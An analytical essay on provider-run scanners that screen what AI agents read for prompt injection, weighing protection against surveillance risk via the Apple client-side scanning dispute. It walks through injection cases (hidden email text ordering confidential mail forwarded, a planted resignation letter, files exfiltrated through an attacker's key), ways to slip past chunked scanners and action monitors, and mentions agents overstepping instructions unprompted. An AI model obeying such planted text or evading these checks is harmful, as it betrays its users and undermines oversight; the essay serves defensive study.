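# Provider-run scanning of what AI agents read: protection against prompt injection and risk of surveillance

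## What an AI agent reads and where a scanner can stand

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Usually, a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic runs the model on its servers, a customer builds a product on the model, and a user gives that product tasks. The agent has to read a lot of material that none of them wrote, and a third party can plant instructions in it that are meant to make the agent act against its user. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Some providers pass all such untrusted material through a content scanner, a program that flags suspected attacks. The scanner is meant to protect the user, but it is also a company's software inspecting the user's mail and files, which raises a worry about surveillance.

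### One task, followed through

When Anthropic released the model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it gave the example of a user asking an agent to read through recent emails and draft replies to any meeting requests.

An AI agent's context is all the text and images the model has available when it decides what to do next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what the context holds in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, before the model produces any output: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the machine the agent is working on, and then the user's message. Each message has a role, and the roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. At this stage, everything in the context comes from parties with a legitimate say in the task.

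The model then works in a loop. To open a mailbox, for example, it emits a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. Ordinary software outside the model runs the tool and returns the output, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains. The output joins the context, and the model either requests another tool or writes its answer. Codex includes earlier messages and tool results in each new request to the model, so a sentence read at the second step is still in the context at the twentieth unless the software has condensed the history.

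For the meeting requests, the agent's first call might return a list of senders and subject lines, and its second the messages themselves. A third might read the calendar, where the event descriptions are often written by whoever sent the invitation. A fourth might open a web page linked in one of the emails. An agent that works through a browser may also take screenshots. With Anthropic's browser extension, whatever is visible in the tab becomes part of the conversation, according to the company's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. Apart from the user's one-sentence request, most of what the agent has read by the time it starts drafting was written by other people.

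Suppose one of the emails, which looks like a vendor inquiry, includes a paragraph in white text on a white background. The user sees a blank space, but the model receives the paragraph like any other text. The paragraph is an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. If the model complies, it can still deliver the drafts as requested, so the user has little reason to suspect anything.

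OpenAI produced a working attack of this kind against its own browser agent and described it in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The company had trained an automated attacker to find such weaknesses, and it placed an email in a test inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacks its system had found. To attack by email, someone needs only the victim's address, not a password or access to the victim's computer. OpenAI also lists attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as possible routes.

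### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

Prompt injection looks much like SQL injection, an attack on older software in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the contents of the field to the database separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command.

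David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that that cure can't be applied to a language model. The model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate, the CV and the hidden text are both tokens in that sequence. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without its privileges tricks into acting for them.

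The roles that Bolin describes carry weight only because the model has learned to give it to them. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". Training the model to respect them helps only up to a point, because attackers can still trick a model that has learned to recognise the separators, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes. The labels can also be coarse. In Anthropic's interface, the output of a customer's tool goes back to the model in a message with the user's role, so the vendor's email has the same role as the user's own request, though an inner tag marks it as a tool result.

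*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of numerical representation, with no enforced separation between them. The proof has three parts: the model cannot reliably recover from that representation where a piece of text came from, untrusted text takes part in the same computation that determines what the model does, and finite training cannot cover the infinitely many ways to word an instruction. The proof does not establish how rare successful attacks can become, and it does not apply to future designs with separate channels for instructions and data. For current agents, the practical aim is therefore to make attacks succeed less often or do less damage when they succeed.

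### What a scanner does, and its two kinds of error

A content scanner is a classifier, a program that sorts its input into classes, here "suspected attack" and "harmless". It typically computes a score for each piece of text or each image and flags those that score above a threshold set by its operator. A false negative, or missed attack, occurs when a planted instruction scores below the threshold, and a false positive occurs when harmless material scores above it. Ordinary email contains many sentences that resemble orders ("please forward this to your whole team today"), and a strict scanner, one with a low threshold, will flag some of them.

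Moving a scanner's threshold to reduce false positives increases misses, and vice versa. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a similar trade-off for an action classifier, which judges what the agent is about to do rather than what it has read. A fast first stage, told to err on the side of blocking, wrongly stopped 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Anthropic then added a slower stage that reconsiders whatever the fast stage has flagged, which cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set contained only 52 actions, all cases of an agent overstepping its instructions without any attacker, so the 17% shows how much safety a designer may give up to interrupt users less often but doesn't measure protection against injection.

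The drawbacks of flagging a text depend on what the software does next. It can withhold the text, stop the agent until the user approves, or pass the text on with a warning. When the content scanner in Anthropic's auto mode finds something suspicious, the agent still gets the web page or file, along with a warning to distrust it and keep to what the user asked for.

### The places where a check can stand

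The vendor's email passes through several points before it reaches the model, and whatever the model does in response passes through one more. A check at each point has access to different information, and different people can read the text there.

| Place | What a check there can see | Who can read the text there |
|---|---|---|
| User's device | Files, pages and messages that pass through the device | The user, and whoever controls the software on the device |
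| Customer's server | Output of the tools that the customer runs | The customer |
| Provider's server, before the model | Everything on its way into the context | The provider's software, and its staff as far as rules and design allow |
| Inside the model | The whole context, as part of the model's normal work | The same people as on the provider's server |
| Moment of action | The proposed action, sometimes with the user's messages or a screenshot | Whoever runs the check |

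How much a customer can check depends on where the tools run. According to Anthropic, the customer's own application executes most tool calls. That application receives the result, such as an email, before the model does, so the customer can scan it before passing it on. But Anthropic can run web search and page fetching on its own servers and send the results straight to the model. The customer then sees them only afterwards, too late to keep them from the model. A scanner on the user's device can't check a page that the provider fetches either, because the page never passes through the device.

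All the routes pass through the provider's server, so it is the natural place for a scanner meant to cover everything the agent reads. Anthropic's auto mode has a scanner there that screens file contents, web pages and the output of other tools before the agent receives them.

The model can be trained to do the check itself. Anthropic plants instructions in simulated web pages during training and rewards the model when it recognises them and refuses to follow them. This doesn't expose the user's mail to any new reader, because the model had to read it anyway.

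A check made when the agent acts does not need to read the email. Auto mode's action classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic deliberately removes everything the tools returned. The hidden paragraph therefore cannot mislead the classifier, and forwarding confidential mail to an unknown address is suspicious whatever prompted it. However, without the tool results, the classifier sometimes cannot distinguish a detail the agent found in a document from one it made up. Such a check can still process private information. A tool call that sends an email contains the email, and the automatic action check in Anthropic's browser extension can access the latest screenshot. Anthropic may keep a copy of that screenshot.

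### What the provider can already read

Providers encrypt this material. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises encryption in transit and in storage. But the provider's machines need the data in readable form to process it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explained in 2024 that a powerful model in a data centre needs unencrypted access to the request and the personal data that comes with it. This rules out ordinary end-to-end encryption, under which only the sender and recipient can read a message, not the company carrying it. If the vendor's email came through an end-to-end encrypted service, that protection ended when the agent sent a copy to the provider.

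Unlike client-side scanning, which checks messages on the user's own device before encryption or after decryption, a scanner on the provider's server therefore does not expose text that encryption had kept from the provider. But it does use the text for a second purpose, and it may create a record that running the model would not have created.

A cloud service can process data without letting its employees read it, but outsiders ordinarily have to trust that it does. Apple has noted that researchers generally cannot verify a company's promise not to log data, and that an administrator dealing with an outage may copy user data by accident. Apple's own system, Private Cloud Compute, is meant to remove the need for trust. The user's device encrypts each request so that only particular servers can read it, and outside researchers can inspect the software those servers run. The servers have no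 remote login for staff and no general-purpose logging, and they delete the data once they have returned the answer. In June 2026 Apple extended the design to Google's data centres for its most demanding work, including tool use by agents (*Expanding Private Cloud Compute*).

### Scanning, keeping, reviewing and reporting

Much of the argument about scanners is about what happens after the scan. Four separate steps can follow, and a provider can take any of them without going on to the next.

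Scanning means computing a score, which can be done without storing anything. Under zero data retention, OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers once it has processed a request, but its safety systems still evaluate each interaction as it happens, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

Keeping, or retention, means storing the content, the flag or the score. Anthropic does not by default retain conversations that come through its API, but its most capable models require storage for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic says this is because some misuse shows only across many requests, for instance when somebody sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI,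 which has been testing a way to detect such patterns without retaining the data. A flag can also prolong storage. If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation on a consumer plan as a breach of the usage policy, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Those periods concern misuse by users, whereas an injection flag concerns a stranger's text, and the user whose mailbox contains it is the intended victim.

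Reviewing means that a person reads the material. Anthropic's staff cannot by default read the conversations it stores for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A small group of approved reviewers can get access through a controlled path, for example after a flag, and every access is logged. Reviewers can also work for the customer instead of the provider. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, from September 2026, announced a scheme for businesses in which Anthropic runs the detection, while the customer can store the data under its own encryption keys and have its own people examine the flags.

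Reporting sends information outside the provider. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Most came from matching uploads against digital fingerprints of known images, which is a different kind of scan from a search for planted instructions. Anthropic also handles data requests from police and governments, which can cover the content of conversations.

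### The question in dispute

People disagree about whether a provider should scan everything its agents read, and their answers depend on four points. The first is whether a scanner stops injection, even by an attacker who keeps rewriting the white paragraph to get past it. The second is how often it flags harmless mail, and what then happens to the mail and to the user's task. The third is that a classifier a provider installs to find planted instructions could later search the same inbox for something else. The fourth is that governments may be able to obtain the records that scanning leaves, or to require a provider to scan for things they choose.

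## The case for scanning everything the agent reads

Anthropic claims the broadest scanning. In November 2025 it wrote of its browser extension, "We scan all untrusted content that enters the model's context window", and it repeats the promise on the extension's current help page. Its claim for its products as a whole is narrower. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 report on the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic says it runs injection scanners across "many" of its products. One of these is Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, where the scanner is always on.

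Providers argue that a scanner catches many attacks before the agent can act on them, with little overhead, and that users can't do this for themselves. They don't present scanning as a cure. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic takes a similar view of all defences that rely on models, including scanners, in *How we contain Claude across products*.

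### From a web page to a score

*BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a scanner that the AI search company Perplexity developed for browser agents. Its designers mark in advance every tool that can return outside material, such as web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. They generally don't mark tools that only calculate. Suppose the agent that is drafting replies to meeting requests opens a web page linked in the vendor's email. The page arrives through a marked tool, so the software sends it to the scanner, which checks it while the agent's model plans its next step.

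The scanner ignores anything that another AI has added to the page, such as an automatic summary. A summary can leave out the planted instruction, and an attacker can deliberately put the instruction where a summariser is likely to skip it. The scanner then cuts long text into chunks that do not overlap and classifies them in parallel. A chunk that scores above the threshold counts as a detection, and one detection is enough to condemn the whole page. If rᵢ is 1 for a flagged chunk and 0 for any other, the verdict on a page of n chunks is

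r₁ OR r₂ OR … OR rₙ

This cautious rule causes more false alarms on long pages. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of harmless ten-chunk pages. The scanner can also miss an instruction that the attacker has split, for example between the footer and a script at the top of the page, because no single chunk contains the whole instruction. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future research. For borderline scores, they propose a second check by a slower model that can reason about the text.

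Using a large general model to scan everything an agent reads would take too long. In Perplexity's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 needed between 23 and 36 seconds for a typical page, depending on its settings, and a complex task can involve hundreds of tool calls. General models also don't produce well-calibrated scores, so an operator can't tune them to a chosen rate of false positives. Perplexity instead trained BrowseSafe, a smaller open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. It needed less than a second per page.

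The training examples included harmless decoys as well as attacks. Ordinary web pages are full of hidden form fields, comments in the code and invisible text for screen readers, which resemble the places where attackers hide instructions. Classifiers trained without such decoys simply memorised the vocabulary of attacks. BrowseSafe scans only text, whereas Anthropic says that the classifiers for its browser extension also check for manipulated images and deceptive buttons or menus.

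### How a probe differs

A classifier like BrowseSafe is a separate model that processes the page independently. A probe instead detects planted instructions from the internal activity of a model as it processes the text. At each layer, a language model computes a new list of numbers, called activations, for each token. To build a probe, engineers collect activations from texts with and without planted instructions and fit a formula that tells the two apart. In the simplest case, the formula gives a score of w · h + b, where h is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

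If the probe runs on the agent's own model, this calculation takes almost no extra compute, because the model has to compute h anyway. A probe may also detect that the model has treated a sentence as an instruction, which the wording alone might not reveal. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, and customers who use a closed model through an API normally receive only its output, so only the provider can run a probe on it.

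The security company NeuralTrust describes a probe of this kind in Anthropic's safeguards against people using its models for hacking. The probe screens activations across all traffic and passes flagged conversations to a language model trained to classify them. Anthropic also calls its injection scanner a probe. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which classifiers replace most permission requests. In its accounts of this mode, Anthropic explains where the scanner operates and what happens after it flags something, but not whether it reads activations or text. Elsewhere, Anthropic writes that a small, fast model can do the inspection.

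### What follows a flag

Perplexity's BrowseSafe design withholds flagged material, whereas auto mode only adds a warning. It replaces the tool's output with a placeholder and tells the agent what happened. Otherwise, the agent might assume a connection had failed and try again. The placeholder leaves out the details of the attack because an agent that knew them might follow the malicious instruction while explaining the danger to the user. The attacker might also learn from the agent's answer how to improve the next attempt.

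Removing suspicious text prevents the agent from reading an injection, but a false alarm deprives the agent of a page it needed. A mistaken warning does little harm, but when the warning is correct, the agent still has to resist text it has read. A flag can also stop the agent from acting. Anthropic's browser extension, for example, blocks an action or pauses it for the user's approval when a classifier detects a risk.

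A fourth response, used with another kind of scanner, is to send the request to a different model. Anthropic's classifiers for hacking and biology look for dangerous requests, and when they flag one in the company's own apps, it goes to an older model. Customers who used Claude Fable 5 through the API got a refusal instead unless they had enabled the fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

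The two kinds of scanner can interfere with each other. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as a coding agent against injection, the hacking classifier rerouted much of the work to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the strongest attacker, every successful attack was against the older model. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### The check on what the agent does

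Anthropic pairs its scanner with an action classifier. The version it first described runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The classifier checks only actions that could do real damage, such as shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. It doesn't check when the agent reads a file or edits one inside the project folder. It compares each action it checks with more than twenty rules, which forbid actions such as sending internal data outside, deleting stored data in bulk or disabling logs. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software asks the user what to do, or ends the run if no user is present.

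The action classifier never reads the vendor's email, so it can still stop the agent from forwarding the confidential messages if the scanner misses the white paragraph. An attack therefore has to defeat both layers independently, as Anthropic puts it in the system card for Claude Opus 5. If the scanner missed one attack in ten, the action classifier missed one in five, and the misses were unrelated, one attack in fifty would get past both.

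However, the scanner and the action classifier may well miss the same attacks. An injected request to send the signed contract to a supplier's new address resembles everyday business, so neither check is likely to flag it, especially if the user asked the agent to handle the supplier's mail. Multiplying the two miss rates would then underestimate the share of attacks that get past both.

Work that one agent delegates to another needs further checks. The second agent treats the first agent's instructions as if they came from its user, so an order that began in a web page would appear to have the user's authority. In auto mode, the action classifier reviews the task when the first agent delegates it. When the second agent returns its results, the classifier reviews everything that agent did, in case it was hijacked by something it read.

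Anthropic is confident in the combination. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title, quotes Cat Wu of Anthropic as saying that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack".

### What other providers document

OpenAI's documented defences combine training, limits on connections and monitoring. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI trained the model to ignore instructions in web pages and tool results, and prevented live connections after tool calls to reduce information leaks. Its earlier browser agent, Operator, launched in January 2025 with a monitor that paused the agent when it detected suspicious content on the screen. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a permission mode called Auto-review, and Anthropic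 commissioned a test comparing it with its own auto mode.

In June 2025 Google described classifiers that filter out emails and files with malicious instructions when its assistant Gemini draws on a user's data. In December 2025 it announced a check for the agent in its Chrome browser that resembles Anthropic's action classifier. A separate model judges each action the agent proposes without seeing the web page itself. Microsoft instead runs a scanner called Prompt Shields as a cloud service, and customers can decide which documents their applications send to it before a model reads them.

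These companies agree on using several layers but differ in who decides whether to scan. Anthropic and Google build scanning into products that people use directly, while Microsoft sells it as a component. Perplexity has also published BrowseSafe's weights, so a customer can run the scanner without sending anything to Perplexity.

### Why users cannot do the checking

Users can't guard against text that they can't see. Perplexity's test pages hide instructions in code comments, invisible form fields and text that the page's styling conceals. Users are also likely to miss visible instructions, because they delegate tasks to an agent precisely so that they don't have to read every page. Scanners are most reliable on the hidden text that users can't check. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 models, which detected attacks in hidden parts of a page more easily than attacks worked into its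 visible sentences.

The traditional safeguard is to make the software ask before it acts. Claude Code originally asked before every command and file change, and Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the requests. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests, which meant many users had stopped supervising individual steps.

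Most requests are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but Anthropic has better evidence of it. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented to them but only 3% of its individual requests, which suggests that they push back when a question seems worth their attention. The company also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks without knowing which behaviour was under study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the action classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

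The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes, and those who approve actions by hand may be doing different work.

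Together, the results are strong evidence against relying on approval prompts but weaker evidence for scanning what the agent reads, because the experiment compared people with an action classifier. There are also other ways to reduce fatigue. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox, which restricts the files and networks an agent can reach, permission requests fell by 84%.

### Why the inspection has to be live

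Anthropic argues that if nobody checks the text beforehand, the attack will not be found in the records afterwards, because a hijacked agent uses permissions that the user has given it. If a poisoned web page gets the agent to send data away, "the log just shows a successful, authorized API call".

In an attack that an outside party reported to Anthropic, a file in a Cowork user's folder contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. Cowork restricts which addresses an agent can contact, but it allowed the upload because the agent needs Anthropic's own address to work. A record of the addresses contacted would have shown nothing unusual.

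Anthropic slightly overstates the problem when it says that no signal remains after such an attack. An investigator could still find the planted instruction in a log that included the full text of every tool result. But finding it then would not bring the files back, and such a log would be a copy of everything the agent had read, which is a greater risk to privacy than a scan that stores nothing.

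The argument is therefore a good reason to check before harm is done. It isn't by itself a reason to prefer a content scanner to an action classifier, since both run before the action.

### What a provider can learn from many customers

Anthropic points out that an attacker can send a successful injection email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. A provider that recognised the email in one inbox could look for it in the other 999, whereas a customer sees only its own users' mail.

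Perplexity's work shows part of this advantage. Zhang and colleagues started from 100,000 anonymised and redacted tool outputs from a browser agent with millions of active users, and used them to make their test pages resemble the pages agents visit. The attacks were artificial, so the traffic did more to help the scanner recognise ordinary pages than real attacks. But the researchers expect borderline cases from live use to reveal new attacks. Anthropic says human security researchers find creative attacks better than automated systems do.

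The advantage also depends on the provider keeping some record of what it flags, since otherwise it can't use an attack on one customer to protect the next. This part of the case therefore conflicts with the promise that a scan need not leave a record.

Providers can also argue that scanning does not expose mail to a new reader, because they already handle the text that agents read. They can use this to answer an objection, but it is not a reason to scan. It also does not apply to customers who run an open-weight model on their own servers, because their text never reaches a provider.

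### Who has to run the scanner

Most of these arguments also apply to scans run by a customer with its own security staff instead of by the provider. The customer's software can detect hidden text as easily as the provider's can. An automatic check relieves tired users no matter who runs it. A scan on the customer's server can also run in real time, provided the customer's own tools fetch the material.

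Suitable scanners are freely available. Besides BrowseSafe, Meta offers PromptGuard-2, which runs on an ordinary processor in about a fifth of a second, and OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies material according to a policy the customer writes. Quality varies widely. On Perplexity's test set, the larger version of PromptGuard-2 caught 22% of attacks and BrowseSafe caught 84%, though Perplexity had trained BrowseSafe on examples of the same type.

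Some checks work better on the user's machine. After the attack on Cowork, Anthropic added a program there that blocks requests to Anthropic unless they carry that session's credential, so the attacker's key no longer works. Anthropic couldn't make this check on its servers because a request from Cowork looks the same there as a request from any other software.

Only the provider can run a probe on a closed model. When the provider itself fetches a web page, only it can check the page before the model reads it. Comparing attacks across customers requires a company that serves many of them, but that could also be an independent security firm.

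The provider's case is strongest for ordinary consumers. Someone who installs a browser extension has no security department and will probably never choose a scanner. In this case the provider also makes the product, so there is no separate customer in between who could do the scanning. Consumers' protection depends mostly on what the product does by default and whether it costs extra. In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its individual and team plans for the computing that the action classifier uses.

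### Present practice and proposals to go further

How much choice users have about scanning depends on the product. Cowork runs the injection scanner whether or not auto mode is on. In Claude Code, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, but users can switch to another mode and administrators can disable it. Auto mode was opt-in at first for enterprise and API customers, though Anthropic said it planned to make it their default too. In October the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps on individual and team plans.

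Anthropic also argues that developers who scan web pages should scan the results of any tool connected to a network just as rigorously, even when they trust the tool. A trustworthy connection to a code library, for example, can still deliver a file that an attacker has written. Anthropic also expects that scanning at the start of each session will have to become more common, because agents increasingly keep notes and files between sessions, and an instruction planted there takes effect every time the agent starts.

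Anthropic addresses these recommendations to other developers and does not ask for a law requiring scanning. It calls on the industry to develop shared benchmarks, norms for disclosing attacks and common standards for identifying agents. But its proposal to scan at the start of a session would extend scanning to the agent's saved memory, which can include notes on the user's preferences and past work. Such notes are more personal than a stranger's email or a public web page.

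## The case against, drawn from the dispute over encrypted messages

Software that scans everything an agent reads for planted instructions could also search for other things. Cryptographers and civil liberties groups raised this kind of objection before today's AI agents existed, when governments and some companies wanted to search private photos and messages for evidence of crime. End-to-end encryption was making such material unreadable to the companies. Client-side scanning, which checks the material on the user's own device, seemed to allow both encryption and searching. The dispute peaked over a plan that Apple announced in August 2021 and never carried out.

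### Apple's plan

Apple wanted iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse while uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) explained the design. A program called NeuralHash would compute a short fingerprint of each photo, known as a perceptual hash. This hash usually stays the same when someone resizes or crops the photo, so the phone could recognise altered copies of a known image, but not new images of abuse.

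The phone would compare each fingerprint with a list from child safety organisations. Apple could not compile the list itself, because NCMEC is the only non-governmental organisation in the United States that may legally possess the images. Apple therefore had to guard against someone adding other pictures to the list, by mistake or under government pressure. It would use only fingerprints that at least two organisations, from countries with different governments, had submitted independently. The list would come inside the operating system and be the same for every user worldwide, and Apple would publish a checksum so that users could confirm this.

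The matching was "blinded", so encryption would hide the list and the result of each comparison from the phone and its owner. The phone would put the unreadable result and a low-resolution copy of the photo in a "safety voucher" and upload it with the photo. Apple's servers could open vouchers only after an account had passed a threshold, initially 30 matches, and then only those for the matching photos. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches of accounts below the threshold.

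The threshold was there to prevent false accusations. When Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with NCMEC's collection, NeuralHash produced three false matches. Apple assumed a much worse rate, one in a million, and promised a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. Suppose a user has a million photos. At the assumed rate, the expected number of false matches is λ = 1, and the user has a 63% chance of at least one. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about

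λ³⁰e^(−λ) / 30! ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻³³

This calculation covers only accidental matches. Someone who makes 30 harmless pictures with matching fingerprints and gets them into a victim's photo library can defeat the threshold, because those errors are not independent. Apple's servers would therefore check the low-resolution copies with a second kind of fingerprint, and reviewers at Apple would look at any that still matched. If the reviewers confirmed abuse, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police.

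The reviewers would judge the pictures themselves, so if someone secretly added a political photo to the list, it would not lead to a report unless the reviewers cooperated. Apple promised to refuse any request for such cooperation. Users who did not want the scan could turn off iCloud Photos.

Apple announced another scan at the same time, for children's accounts in its Messages app. If a parent enabled it, a model on the child's phone would warn the child before they viewed or sent a sexually explicit image. Parents of children under 13 could choose to receive a notice if the child went ahead. Neither Apple nor the police would receive any information from the scan.

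### Objections and withdrawal

EFF, an American digital rights group, joined more than 90 other organisations in asking Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, to stop the plan. EFF thought both scans could easily be abused, particularly in countries that already practise censorship and surveillance. On its campaign page, it called the plan a surrender to governments that had spent years asking for a way around Apple's encryption.

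*Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that outsiders took barely two weeks to reverse engineer a version of NeuralHash already present on iPhones. Within 48 hours of the code's publication, anonymous programmers had made pairs of different pictures with the same fingerprint, and they released tools for making more.

Apple paused the plan in early September 2021 and told Wired in December 2022 that it had abandoned it, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023). iClarified's *Apple Abandons Planned 'Backdoor' for iPhone* (2022) reported that the company would invest in the warnings in Messages instead.

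Apple gave fuller reasons only in August 2023, in a letter to a child safety group that had complained about the withdrawal. Pitz's *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan* reprints the letter, in which Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote that scanning everyone's private iCloud content would give data thieves new openings and could create a desire to search other encrypted services and other kinds of content. He added that a system designed for one government might have to serve others, and that scanners on other platforms had caught innocent people for sharing ordinary pictures of their babies.

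Two years earlier, Apple had presented technical safeguards against several of these dangers. Neuenschwander asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to search for something else, such as political activity. He did not point to a flaw in the cryptography. Apple had a commercial reason to give this answer, because it sells its products partly on privacy. Still, it knew the safeguards well, having built them, and it no longer thought them sufficient.

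### The supporters' best argument

Ian Levy, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made the most careful case for client-side scanning in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They stress that they are not setting out government policy.

Levy and Robinson begin by noting that end-to-end encryption stops a company's servers from checking messages for known images of abuse or for signs that an adult is grooming a child. In 2021 British police arrested or interviewed more than 6,500 people over offences related to child abuse, and the authorities safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson concede that the data do not show how much of this resulted from companies' reports.

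They then argue that critics have concentrated on offenders who exchange known images, which is only one of the seven patterns of abuse they identify. The objections are stronger for some patterns than for others. An offender who trades images with other offenders may well install a modified app that disables the scanner. A child whom a stranger is grooming almost certainly won't, so a scanner on the child's phone is hard to evade. The groomer also gains nothing by sending the child a harmless picture that sets off an alarm. If someone sends such pictures to frame an innocent person, the alarm must pass several independent checks before it reaches the police.

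To address the worry that the list of targets would grow, Levy and Robinson propose that child protection organisations keep one consistent list, with cryptographic proof that nobody has altered it. Auditors could inspect the list privately and then vouch for it in public.

One of Levy and Robinson's proposals closely resembles scanning for prompt injection. A language model on the child's phone would look for signs of grooming, warn the child, and suggest reporting the conversation to human moderators. No message would reach the company unless the child agreed. Levy and Robinson believe this approach avoids many weaknesses of other designs. But they also consider letting the app report without asking in some cases, for instance after a highly reliable image match or when a child is in imminent danger. Software built to warn users could therefore later report to the company without their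 consent.

### The argument of *Bugs in our pockets*

Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the founders of modern cryptography, wrote *Bugs in our pockets* with twelve other researchers. The paper concludes that no form of client-side scanning can substantially help the police without seriously endangering the privacy and security of law-abiding people.

Their first objection is that client-side scanning searches everyone. Police who want to tap a phone normally need grounds to suspect somebody and a court's permission. Wiretaps are also expensive, costing an average of $119,000 each in the United States in 2020. Abelson and colleagues regard this expense as a protection, because it forces the police to choose their targets. Once every phone has a scanner, searching one more person costs almost nothing. The scanner can also reach files that the owner never meant to share. Apple's plan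 covered only photos on their way to iCloud, but a small change to the software would have removed that limit.

The next premise is that outsiders cannot check what the scanner looks for. Publishing images of child abuse is illegal, so the public has to trust whoever compiles the list of images to match. Apple's audit could have confirmed that the fingerprints on the list came from two organisations, but not that the original pictures showed abuse. Two governments could also agree on what to list, and the researchers ask what Apple would do with a list from Russia and Belarus.

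An attacker could also alter a genuine abuse image until it had the same fingerprint as another picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests, and then submit the abuse image to the list. Anyone who inspected the list would find only abuse images, yet phones would flag the protest photo. This weakens Levy and Robinson's proposal for a cryptographically protected list, because even a list that nobody has altered can match images that aren't on it. In Apple's design, the human reviewers would have been the main defence against this attack.

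Abelson and colleagues then argue that a scanner is easy to repurpose. A government looking for dissidents might only have to add pictures of protest leaders to the list. A software update could extend the search from photos to text or speech, and Apple could lower its threshold of 30. Only policy would prevent these changes. The researchers doubt that Apple could always resist government pressure, because it had already moved Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres under a state-owned company's control and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store. Neither case involved scanning, so they support the researchers' prediction but don't prove it.

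Some determined offenders would switch to an app without a scanner. Others could alter their images to escape detection. In one experiment that the researchers cite, nearly invisible changes hid 99.9% of the images tested. A looser matching rule would catch more of these but flag far too many harmless pictures for people to review. Levy and Robinson reply that they know of no real attack on such fingerprints in more than a decade of use. But companies had used them on their own servers, where attackers could not study the software. If the scanner is on a phone, attackers can study it and test altered images against it.

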